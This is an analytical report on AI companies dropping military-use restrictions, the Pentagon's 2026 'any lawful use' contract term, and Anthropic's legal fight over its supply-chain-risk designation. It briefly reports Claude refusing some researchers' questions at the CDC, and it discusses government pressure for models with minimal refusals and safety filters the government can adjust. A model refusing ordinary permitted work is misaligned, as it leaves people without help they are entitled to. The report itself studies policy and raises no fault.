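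Clegg's main argument was that America and other democracies would benefit if American open-source models did better than Chinese ones. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama, and Gizmodo's *Meta Wants You to Know It Really Loves America* connected that report to Meta's policy change. Gizmodo also noted that anyone who obtains an open model can do more or less what they like with it. That is a fair point against the old ban, which probably restrained American contractors, who respect licences, more than it restrained the Chinese army.

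Clegg wrote of responsible uses and of efficiency in public services, but the new uses weren't necessarily modest. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* describes Meta's partners using Llama for logistics, cybersecurity and tracing terrorists' finances. It also describes Defense Llama, a version that the company Scale AI adapted to help plan military operations and analyze an adversary's vulnerabilities.

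On 7 November, three days after Meta's announcement, Anthropic and Palantir announced that American defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software, on systems cleared for classified data. They said Claude would process large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and help officials decide quickly, while leaving the decisions to the officials. The June exceptions had concerned intelligence analysis, but this partnership also named defense agencies as customers, and Anthropic published no new rule to accompany it. Palantir already knew the government's contracting rules, which gives firms an advantage, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024).

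OpenAI went further on 4 December, when it announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons. The companies would use OpenAI's models to improve systems that detect, assess and respond to hostile drones, which OpenAI presented as a way to protect American military personnel. OpenAI didn't change its usage policies, which prohibited using its service to develop or use weapons, so the partnership relied on not counting drone defense as weapons work. Suchman had described almost exactly this possibility eleven months earlier. Shooting down an unmanned aircraft need not hurt anyone, but the software that identifies the target is clearly part of the system that shoots it down.

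OpenAI's public wording no longer reliably shows what it lets military customers do. Its policies that took effect on 20 November 2026 still prohibit developing, buying or using weapons, including conventional ones. They also require OpenAI's approval for any national security use, and OpenAI may grant particular partners exceptions case by case. Anthropic set up much the same arrangement in 2024, with a strict rule for the public and separate terms for selected governments.

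### Google removes its pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 principles with new ones that had no list of applications it would not pursue. *Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the change, kept parts of two of the four earlier promises in a weaker form.

| What Google promised in 2018 not to pursue | What the 2025 post put in its place |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks | A promise to assess whether benefits substantially outweigh potential risks |
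| Weapons and other technologies meant mainly to injure people | No equivalent |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No equivalent |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | A promise to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of both |

Under its 2018 pledge, Google would have refused to build a weapon, even one that complied with international law and that Google thought would do more good than harm. After February 2025, it could agree to build such a weapon.

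Google justified the change by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that there was a global competition for AI leadership, and that democracies should lead in AI. It argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should therefore work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The American privacy organization EPIC replied in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the new commitments were too vague to replace the old ones, at a time when armies were increasingly using AI in bombing and other warfare. It wanted Google to keep its original promise and put preventing harm ahead of profit.

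EPIC has the stronger argument about precision. The claim that democracies should lead in AI may be right, but it supports almost any military contract with a democratic government. Google did not explain why democratic leadership in AI also required dropping the promise on surveillance.

### Did the companies copy one another?

None of the four companies cited a rival's policy change as a reason for its own. OpenAI cited clarity and the DARPA project, Anthropic the needs of government users, Meta competition with China, and Google global competition and the role of democracies. Stated reasons are weak evidence, so this counts only slightly against the idea that the companies were matching each other's changes.

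Anthropic could have been responding to OpenAI's change in January, but not to Meta's in November 2024, which was announced only three days before its own. Claude was already running inside Palantir's platform by then, and getting a model onto a classified system takes far longer than three days. Anthropic had also written the necessary exceptions in the spring.

A national security memorandum that President Biden issued on 24 October 2024 explains the cluster better. It directed defense and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced AI more quickly, and both November announcements came within two weeks of it. Those deals must have been in preparation before the memorandum appeared, but the memorandum was also being prepared then, and companies that dealt with these agencies would have known that policy was moving toward faster adoption.

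The change of administration explains much less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all loosened their rules while Biden was president, and Meta did so the day before the election. Only Google's change came after the inauguration, about two weeks later. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) highlighted that timing and Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI safety. The repeal ended duties such as sharing safety test results with the government, but it didn't lift any ban on weapons work, because the ban was Google's own. If the new administration influenced Google, it probably did so by making such work more welcome and criticism from Washington less likely.

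The timing makes the war in Ukraine an unlikely direct cause, since Russia invaded in February 2022 and OpenAI kept its ban for almost two more years. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* suggests that the war and China's activities accelerated military use of AI, which would make the war a reason for the Pentagon's interest more than for any company's rule change. Meta named China, and Google plainly had it in mind, but rivalry with China was constant throughout these years and can't explain why a company dropped its ban in a particular month. The exception is the report about Chinese researchers using Llama, which gave Meta a reason to act that week. Meta's change still wasn't matching as defined earlier, because no competitor had changed a rule.

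Google is the most plausible case of a company loosening its ban to match competitors. It moved last, more than a year after OpenAI and after three direct competitors had entered defense work without any obvious loss of customers. Its principles also gave some weight to what others supplied. In 2018 Google promised to consider whether a technology was unique or generally available, and in 2025 it again mentioned whether a project relied on "widely-available technology". A company that reasons this way has less cause to refuse a contract that its competitors will accept.

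But Google had kept its pledge for more than six years while Amazon and Microsoft had no such rule, which suggests that the existence of unrestricted rivals was not enough to make it drop the pledge. By 2025, the military market for general AI models had grown, and Google's employees had less power to stop military work. The company had given way to them in 2018, but in April 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Either change might have been enough to end the pledge. I think the decisions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made it easier for Google to drop it, but Google might well have done so anyway.

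### The Pentagon as a customer

Pentagon demand is the best-supported common cause, partly because it predates all these changes. Bowne (2023), an American military officer and lawyer, surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms of many sizes and then interviewed some of them for his doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. He found that the industry saw the Defense Department as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, which he considered among the greatest obstacles. He completed the thesis in February 2023, eleven months before OpenAI deleted its ban, so firms didn't need a rival's example to want the department's business.

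Ethical limits remained part of the relationship. One of Bowne's six recommendations is for the department to work with companies, universities and foreign partners on an ethical framework for developing and using AI. His findings describe AI firms in general, so they can't establish what motivated OpenAI or Google.

In mid-2025 the demand led to large contracts. In June the Defense Department awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for both combat and administrative use. In July it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling. The awards came too late to have caused the earlier changes, unless the companies had anticipated them. The sums were also small compared with the companies' commercial prospects, though a firm might reasonably have seen the contracts as a way into a much larger market.

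Buying from four companies at once also made each one easier for the department to replace. Yet Anthropic's contract had the same maximum value as the others, even though its public policy still prohibited designing weapons and many kinds of surveillance. As late as July 2025, a company could keep some limits and still get the contract, which makes it harder to argue that the Pentagon had forced Google to drop its whole pledge five months earlier. That autumn, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reported that Anthropic's refusal to allow surveillance work was already annoying the Trump administration, and in 2026 the Pentagon began to insist on "any lawful use".

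## How did "any lawful use" become the Pentagon's standard term in 2026?

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. The term lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, without further limits from the vendor. Hegseth also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

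The second instruction may go further than the first. Even when a contract permits a use, the model's training or filters can cause it to refuse. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads Hegseth's wording as covering these technical safeguards as well as vendors' written rules.

The rest of the memo is mostly about speed. Hegseth wanted the latest models in military hands within 30 days of their public release, and he created a board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. He accepted that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Defense One (2026) took the new contract language to mean that AI would have to meet only the department's general legal standard for the use of force, instead of a higher one written for AI.

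### Who should set the limits?

The department argues that the military, not the companies that sell it software, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. Officials told Axios that they could not argue with Anthropic over individual uses before or after an operation (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, objected to leaving the military's rules in the hands of "one private company" (quoted in Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026).

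This worry is reasonable, because voters can't remove a company's executives, and a vendor that disabled its model in the middle of an operation could get people killed. Some critics of military AI share part of the concern. Heidy Khlaaf, now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) that private corporations were making decisions about warfare that properly belong to states.

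The counter-argument is that the law lags behind what AI models can do. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that American agencies may lawfully buy personal data from brokers, and that no law stops them from having AI analyze it. Before such models existed, an agency could lawfully buy the location records of a million phones, but its analysts could study only a few of the owners. A model could compile a file on every one of them.

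The law also sets few limits on autonomous weapons. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal ones. The main rule is the department's own Directive 3000.09, which the department can revise itself. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Vendors are not necessarily the right ones to fill gaps in the law. Daniel Castro wanted Congress to set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, instead of leaving them to executive pressure or private contracts (summarized in ITIF, 2026). That is probably the best answer in principle. But Congress was making little progress, as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported in April, and companies had to decide what to sign in the meantime.

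### xAI and OpenAI sign first

When Hegseth signed the memo, Claude was the only model from the four leading companies on the military's classified networks. Axios reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ran on unclassified systems, where their makers had already lifted the ordinary safeguards. One of its sources thought "all lawful use" hardly mattered there, because people mostly wanted help with their slides. The term mattered much more on the classified networks, which carry intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations.

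xAI accepted it first. By 19 February the company had told the Pentagon that it would allow all lawful use at any level of classification, and on 23 February a defense official confirmed a signed deal in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Since xAI seems never to have had a ban on military use, it probably had little to give up.

Administration officials insisted that OpenAI and Google would have to accept the same standard. They had also sped up talks with both companies, because they might soon need a replacement for Claude. On 23 February one source still described OpenAI as "not close to getting a deal".

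Four days later, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI announced a classified deal with the Pentagon. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later admitted the deal was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

OpenAI gave its reasons for the deal the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said it had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready, that the military needed strong models, and that it wanted to calm the dispute between the government and the AI companies. It also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every other company. OpenAI and the Pentagon had already signed a document on 6 February agreeing to expand OpenAI's 2025 contract, according to The Intercept.

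### Google and the May agreements

On 28 April Google confirmed that it too had agreed to classified use of its AI. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that the terms covered "any lawful government purpose". Hundreds of employees had just asked the company to refuse. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military (Fortune, 2026). Its statement to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*) stressed logistics, cybersecurity, translation, and vehicle and aircraft maintenance, though the contract evidently allowed much more.

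On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported, and left Anthropic out. The eight were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that had not yet publicly released a model. According to Warren, the department disclosed almost nothing about these contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use". She asked for the full texts, and asked whether all eight were the same and whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic.

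The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, was also writing rules for AI vendors. By March it had drafted a clause that would stop a model from refusing work because of its vendor's policies, Tillipman writes. In October a GSA rule on AI contracts was still a proposal, according to Mondaq's *When Commercial AI Meets Defense Data*.

The Defense Department also issued contract language on political bias that month. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* reports that vendors would have 15 business days to answer a complaint about a model's output, and that officials could ask for details of the model's safeguards and content moderation. This language gives the department another way to influence how a vendor's model behaves, though it doesn't extend the "any lawful use" term.

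### How the terms compare

None of the three companies has published its full contract, though OpenAI has published some clauses. Outsiders know Google's terms only from press accounts, and they know little about xAI's beyond officials' statements that it accepted the standard.

| | xAI | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the terms | Officials' statements | Clauses published by OpenAI | Press accounts |
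| Permitted use | "All lawful use" | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | No known limit | Model may not independently direct them where law or department policy requires human control | Model "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Domestic surveillance | No known limit | No intentional surveillance of Americans | Model "should not be used for" mass surveillance; the words on human oversight may apply here too |
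| Control of safety filters | Unknown | OpenAI | Google must adjust them at the government's request |
| Veto over lawful operations | Unknown | None in the published clauses | Expressly none |
| Known later amendments | None | Surveillance limits tightened in March | None |

OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on rules that the government can change. If the department stopped requiring human control in some situation, the published clause would no longer seem to apply there. OpenAI says its contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stand today. The published text partly supports this, because it cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023. But that citation is in a sentence about testing, and the sentence about human control refers to department policy without a date. Tillipman argues that nobody can judge how this provision works without seeing the whole agreement.

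The contract also limits OpenAI's models to cloud deployment, so the military can't load one onto a drone. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device itself. The limit should prevent ChatGPT from steering a drone that has lost its connection, but a model in a data center could still help choose the drone's target.

Google's reported wording mentions target selection but may not be legally binding. The Decoder reports that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the phrase "should not be used for" has no legal weight, so ignoring it wouldn't breach the contract. According to The Information, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire.

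OpenAI's surveillance terms improved after the deal. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing law. This left room for agencies to analyze data they had lawfully bought. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced new wording on 2 March that ruled out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. OpenAI also said that military intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed to the surveillance wording but had not formally signed it.

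The amendment addresses much of Jain's objection, but it covers only intentional surveillance. Suppose an analyst asks a model to map a foreign suspect's contacts, and the result includes detailed profiles of a hundred Americans. The government could say it never intended to monitor them. Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" could nullify the whole prohibition unless the contract defines surveillance or controls such by-products.

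The biggest known difference is over safety filters. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the filters and monitoring that surround its models, and that its own security-cleared staff will stay involved. The filters could block a forbidden use as it happens, whereas a contract dispute might take months. But it isn't clear what would happen if they blocked something lawful. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to tolerate these controls "even if our safety stack annoys them".

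Government records obtained by The Intercept include a version of OpenAI's expanded contract that called for models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work. OpenAI and the Pentagon say that this was a draft, that OpenAI rejected the language, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon probably wanted such models, but the document doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed to supply them.

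The OpenAI amendment dated 27 February also has a "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted completely. The records released for Google and xAI contain no such section, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). This is only weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

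OpenAI and Google seem closer together on operational decisions. Google's reported contract with the government gives the company no right to "control or veto" lawful decisions, and Altman told OpenAI's staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions." OpenAI can terminate its own contract if the government breaks it, but by then the forbidden use would already have happened.

### Google leaves a drone contest

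Google's withdrawal from a Pentagon contest in February ran counter to the trend of loosening restrictions. The contest offered $100 million in prizes for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google's entry was among the successful submissions, but on 11 February the company told the government that it was pulling out. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* reports that Google officially blamed a lack of "resourcing", and that a spokesperson said it wanted to focus on work where its models were most effective.

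xAI, OpenAI and Palantir had also advanced, so Google was leaving work that its competitors were still pursuing. It had deleted its pledge against weapons a year earlier, and no public rule required it to leave. Even Anthropic had submitted a proposal, during its dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). A company can therefore be stricter than its rivals about one military project and looser about another.

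The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* suggests that Google distinguishes between selling access to a general model and building a particular weapon. This distinction limits what Google's engineers build, but it restricts the Pentagon much less, because the Pentagon can use Gemini for any lawful purpose on networks that also handle targeting. The withdrawal was also easier than refusing the contract term would have been, since Google gave up a chance at part of a $100 million prize but could still sell its models to the whole department.

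Google kept its decision quiet, so it gave rivals no public example to follow at the time. The public learned of the decision only on 28 April, the same day Google confirmed the classified deal.

### One buyer or a chain of rivals?

The Pentagon imposed the term "any lawful use". Hegseth ordered it for every AI contract before any of these classified deals, and officials told OpenAI and Google that they would have to accept it, so the three companies' agreement to nearly the same phrase is not evidence that they copied one another. The longer list of companies in May adds little evidence, because Amazon and Microsoft had no pledge to drop and Reflection had no public model to restrict.

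OpenAI's timing has more to do with Anthropic's refusal than with xAI's loosening. Anthropic had kept its restrictions, so the Pentagon needed a replacement for Claude, and OpenAI was available. If xAI had also refused, the Pentagon would have needed OpenAI even more, though OpenAI might have been able to demand better terms.

Competition did affect the bargaining. While Claude was the only model on classified networks, a senior official admitted that replacing it would be massively disruptive. Each company that signed made the Pentagon's threat to drop a supplier more believable. Altman told employees that at least one other company, presumably xAI, would tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". He was explaining why the government might not tolerate OpenAI's safeguards forever, so the remark is better evidence of pressure on OpenAI's filters than of why the company signed.

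Google's reasons are harder to judge. It signed two months after OpenAI and, according to Axios, accepted looser terms on safety settings. If Google had only wanted to match OpenAI, it could have held out for the terms OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer everyone. The Pentagon may have had more leverage by April, with two suppliers already signed, or Google may have cared less about controlling the filters. In either case, the department was firm about lawful use but flexible on other terms.

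Warren cites a New York Times report that Pentagon officials also hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. The government's demand was a common cause of its rivals' deals, but those deals then added to the pressure on Anthropic, the only company that had refused.

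## What did it cost Anthropic to keep its restrictions?

In its talks with the Department of War over the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic agreed to give up nearly all its restrictions on military use but kept two. The department could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic's policy for defense work already allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out these facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), drawing on emails, sworn statements and government files.

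The dispute began when the department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with Americans' data when they wrote existing law. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

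Both limits were only promises in a contract. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that scores the risk of each request, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The department could probably have broken either promise without Anthropic finding out. The limits therefore restrained the military less than the argument over them suggests. Much of that argument was about whether a vendor should be able to set such terms at all.

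### From the ultimatum to the designations

On 24 February, Secretary Hegseth told Amodei in a meeting that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

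Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave heavy users such as the department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position and that Hegseth had no legal power to impose such a ban.

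The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received two designation letters on 4 March. That morning, Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here" in an email about the latest contract draft.

### What the two laws allow

Each letter relied on a different law. The first law, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the Secretary bar a company from supplying technology for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command or weapons. Congress passed it in 2010 because it feared attacks through a global supply chain. The law applies only to the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Before acting, the Secretary has to consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify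 Congress.

The second letter relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, which lets agencies exclude a supplier from both their contracts and the subcontracts under them. Its definition of risk covers someone who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, Anthropic argued that this last phrase also requires malice, because the acts listed before it are hostile.

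Neither law supported the ban Hegseth had announced. According to Mondaq, the government conceded in court that he could not forbid contractors from all business with Anthropic. Mondaq reported in the spring that government lawyers also accepted that a defense contractor could use Claude for commercial work and for other agencies. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the department had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs under FASCSA to apply the designation broadly.

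### Retaliation or a contract dispute?

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one against each designation. In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, a temporary order that blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation. She thought these measures looked like "classic First Amendment retaliation". A week later, the General Services Administration restored Anthropic's products to its civilian purchasing channels. But on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The court reasoned that the financial harm to one company was "relatively contained" and that judges should not manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

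In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on every claim except one about the limits of presidential power. She held that Anthropic's public statements about military AI were protected speech, even though they concerned a contract under negotiation. Officials had themselves tied the punishment to that speech. Hegseth complained of arrogance and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile in the press.

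The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and Lin found that it had not shown this. The department had worked with Anthropic under similar limits for two years, given it a top-secret clearance and praised its product. The government's lawyers also weakened their case by saying they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. This implied that the risk would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted the terms on 27 February.

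Michael had also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. According to unrebutted evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The department and its cloud providers test each replacement first. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

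The D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld the other designation on 25 September, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that FASCSA requires no bad motive. He wrote that the question turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The Secretary's finding only had to be reasonable, and the majority thought it was, because Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency, and the company had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. The majority also found that prompt notice and a later chance to respond satisfied due process.

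On free speech, the majority saw no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation. It concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252, which would have made this designation unlawful too.

The two courts were interpreting different laws, and Katsas did not dispute Lin's reading of the law in her case. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. The timing gives the majority some support, because Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to a contract term. On the other hand, newspapers had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and if the government had objected only to a contract term, it could have stopped buying from Anthropic.

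Lin's account of the facts also seems to weaken some of the majority's evidence. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. According to Michael, the objection to an operation was a remark that an Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

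The majority's reasoning about training could apply to any developer, since all of them shape how their models behave. OpenAI says it controls its filters, and that control arguably gives it more power to interrupt a mission than Anthropic had with Claude Gov.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), a small-blog post that quotes the filing. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, as Foretek (2026) reported. Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has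 reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

That day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk because it prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's public policy has included such rules, but the undisputed record in California shows that it had offered the department terms with only two limits. Michael's explanation therefore makes the disagreement sound much wider than it was when the talks broke down.

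### Counting the losses

The evidence for Anthropic's losses ranges from court findings to the company's own unexplained totals.

| Loss | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department agreement | Up to $200 million over two years | Court record |
| Use on defense systems | Removal within 180 days | Department memo |
| Revenue from defense contractors and related clients | 50–100% at risk | Sworn company estimate |
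| Total revenue in 2026 | "Multiple billions of dollars" at risk | Sworn company estimate |
| Business already lost | Billions of dollars | Company claim |
| One partner's work for a civilian agency | Part of a multimillion-dollar annual relationship | Sworn company statement |
| Legal fees and executives' time | Unknown | No public figure |

The direct contract was the smallest of the large losses, worth at most $100 million a year on average. Government agencies supplied less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to a share prospectus seen by Reuters and reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If that figure includes 2026, it may understate what Anthropic gave up, because the government was removing Anthropic's products for part of that year.

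The Pentagon took longer to stop using Claude than the political announcements suggested. It kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department had nearly finished moving its classified work to other models. Anthropic was the first leading developer on those networks and has lost that position, which may be worth more over time than the contract.

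Anthropic risked losing more business from contractors than from the department itself. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm after the February announcements. Mondaq reports that some contractors had to certify that they didn't use Claude, and others rebuilt their software around different models. They could return after a court victory, but those that already paid to switch may not want to pay to switch back.

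Anthropic described the danger differently to its customers and to the courts. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the vast majority of them were unaffected. A few days later, the company told judges that it could lose billions. Both statements can be true, because Amodei was describing the narrow letter, while the court estimate was for losses if Hegseth's wider ban stood. But Anthropic had an interest in reassuring customers and in persuading judges that the harm was severe.

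*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) repeats Anthropic's later claim that the designation had already cost it billions in lost business. No court has tested that figure or awarded damages, so it deserves less weight than the sworn estimates, which are themselves forecasts by an interested party.

The dispute has also taken up senior people's time. Anthropic has been litigating in two courts, and a government appeal is on hold in a third. Its chief science officer, head of policy and head of public sector all gave sworn statements, and Amodei spent three months exchanging emails and contract drafts with Michael. Meanwhile, the company was raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public.

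### Gains, and what revenue growth hides

Refusing brought Anthropic goodwill that may have some value. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket. Researchers are expensive and hard to hire, so sympathy among rivals' staff could help with recruitment, though signing a brief is a much smaller step than changing jobs. The publicity probably brought some new subscribers too, but to count them as a gain, we'd need to know how many would have signed up anyway and how many stayed.

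Investors kept funding Anthropic after the ultimatum. The funding it had announced beforehand, on 12 February, valued it at $380 billion. A later round valued it at $965 billion, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO*. Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

These figures are weak evidence of what refusing would have cost Anthropic without Lin's injunction. The government's lawyers cited news of Anthropic's revenue growth in April and June as evidence that the designation had not damaged the company's reputation. Lin gave this little weight because the injunction had blocked most of the punishment by then.

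Even without the injunction, the growth figures would be poor evidence of what the restrictions cost Anthropic. Suppose a company's revenue would have grown from $10 billion to $40 billion in a year, but a boycott holds it to $36 billion. Its revenue has more than tripled, and the boycott has still cost it $4 billion. Anthropic was selling new models in a booming market, so its revenue could easily rise while it lost a lot of business. Its growth also doesn't prove that refusing won it customers.

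The share price is no better a measure, because it had already fallen before Michael's CNBC interview. The stock peaked at $115.10 on its first day of trading and closed at $97.17 the day before the interview. On the morning of the interview, it was trading around $87.

Anthropic's newest model also limited how far the government could go against the company. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and senior White House officials were soon discussing how to work together on it. The National Security Agency began using it that month, according to news reports cited in the California case. A company with a less useful model would probably have fared much worse that spring.

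### Rivals, customers and the state

Anthropic's losses came from three sources, and only one is the kind that makes competitors loosen their rules.

A company's restrictions lose it business when a customer wants something they forbid and a rival will provide it. The Pentagon is the only clear example of such a customer. No bank or hospital is known to have left Claude because of the limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so those two limits seem to have cost Anthropic little in the ordinary market.

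A customer may also stop buying because it dislikes the terms, whether or not a rival offers better ones. Everyone in the dispute accepted that the department could do this. Amodei had offered to help it leave, and Lin's injunction did not require it to use Claude. Losing the department as a customer would by itself have cost Anthropic the rest of the $200 million agreement and any defense contracts that might have followed. A rival's willingness to sign did make it easier for the department to leave.

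Punishment by the state covers what the government did beyond choosing its own supplier. Trump's order applied to the Treasury, the housing finance regulator and other agencies that had no part in the dispute. The partner that switched to a competing model did so to serve the Food and Drug Administration, which had not asked for autonomous weapons. That loss counts as punishment even though a rival got the business, because the government's action against Anthropic caused it.

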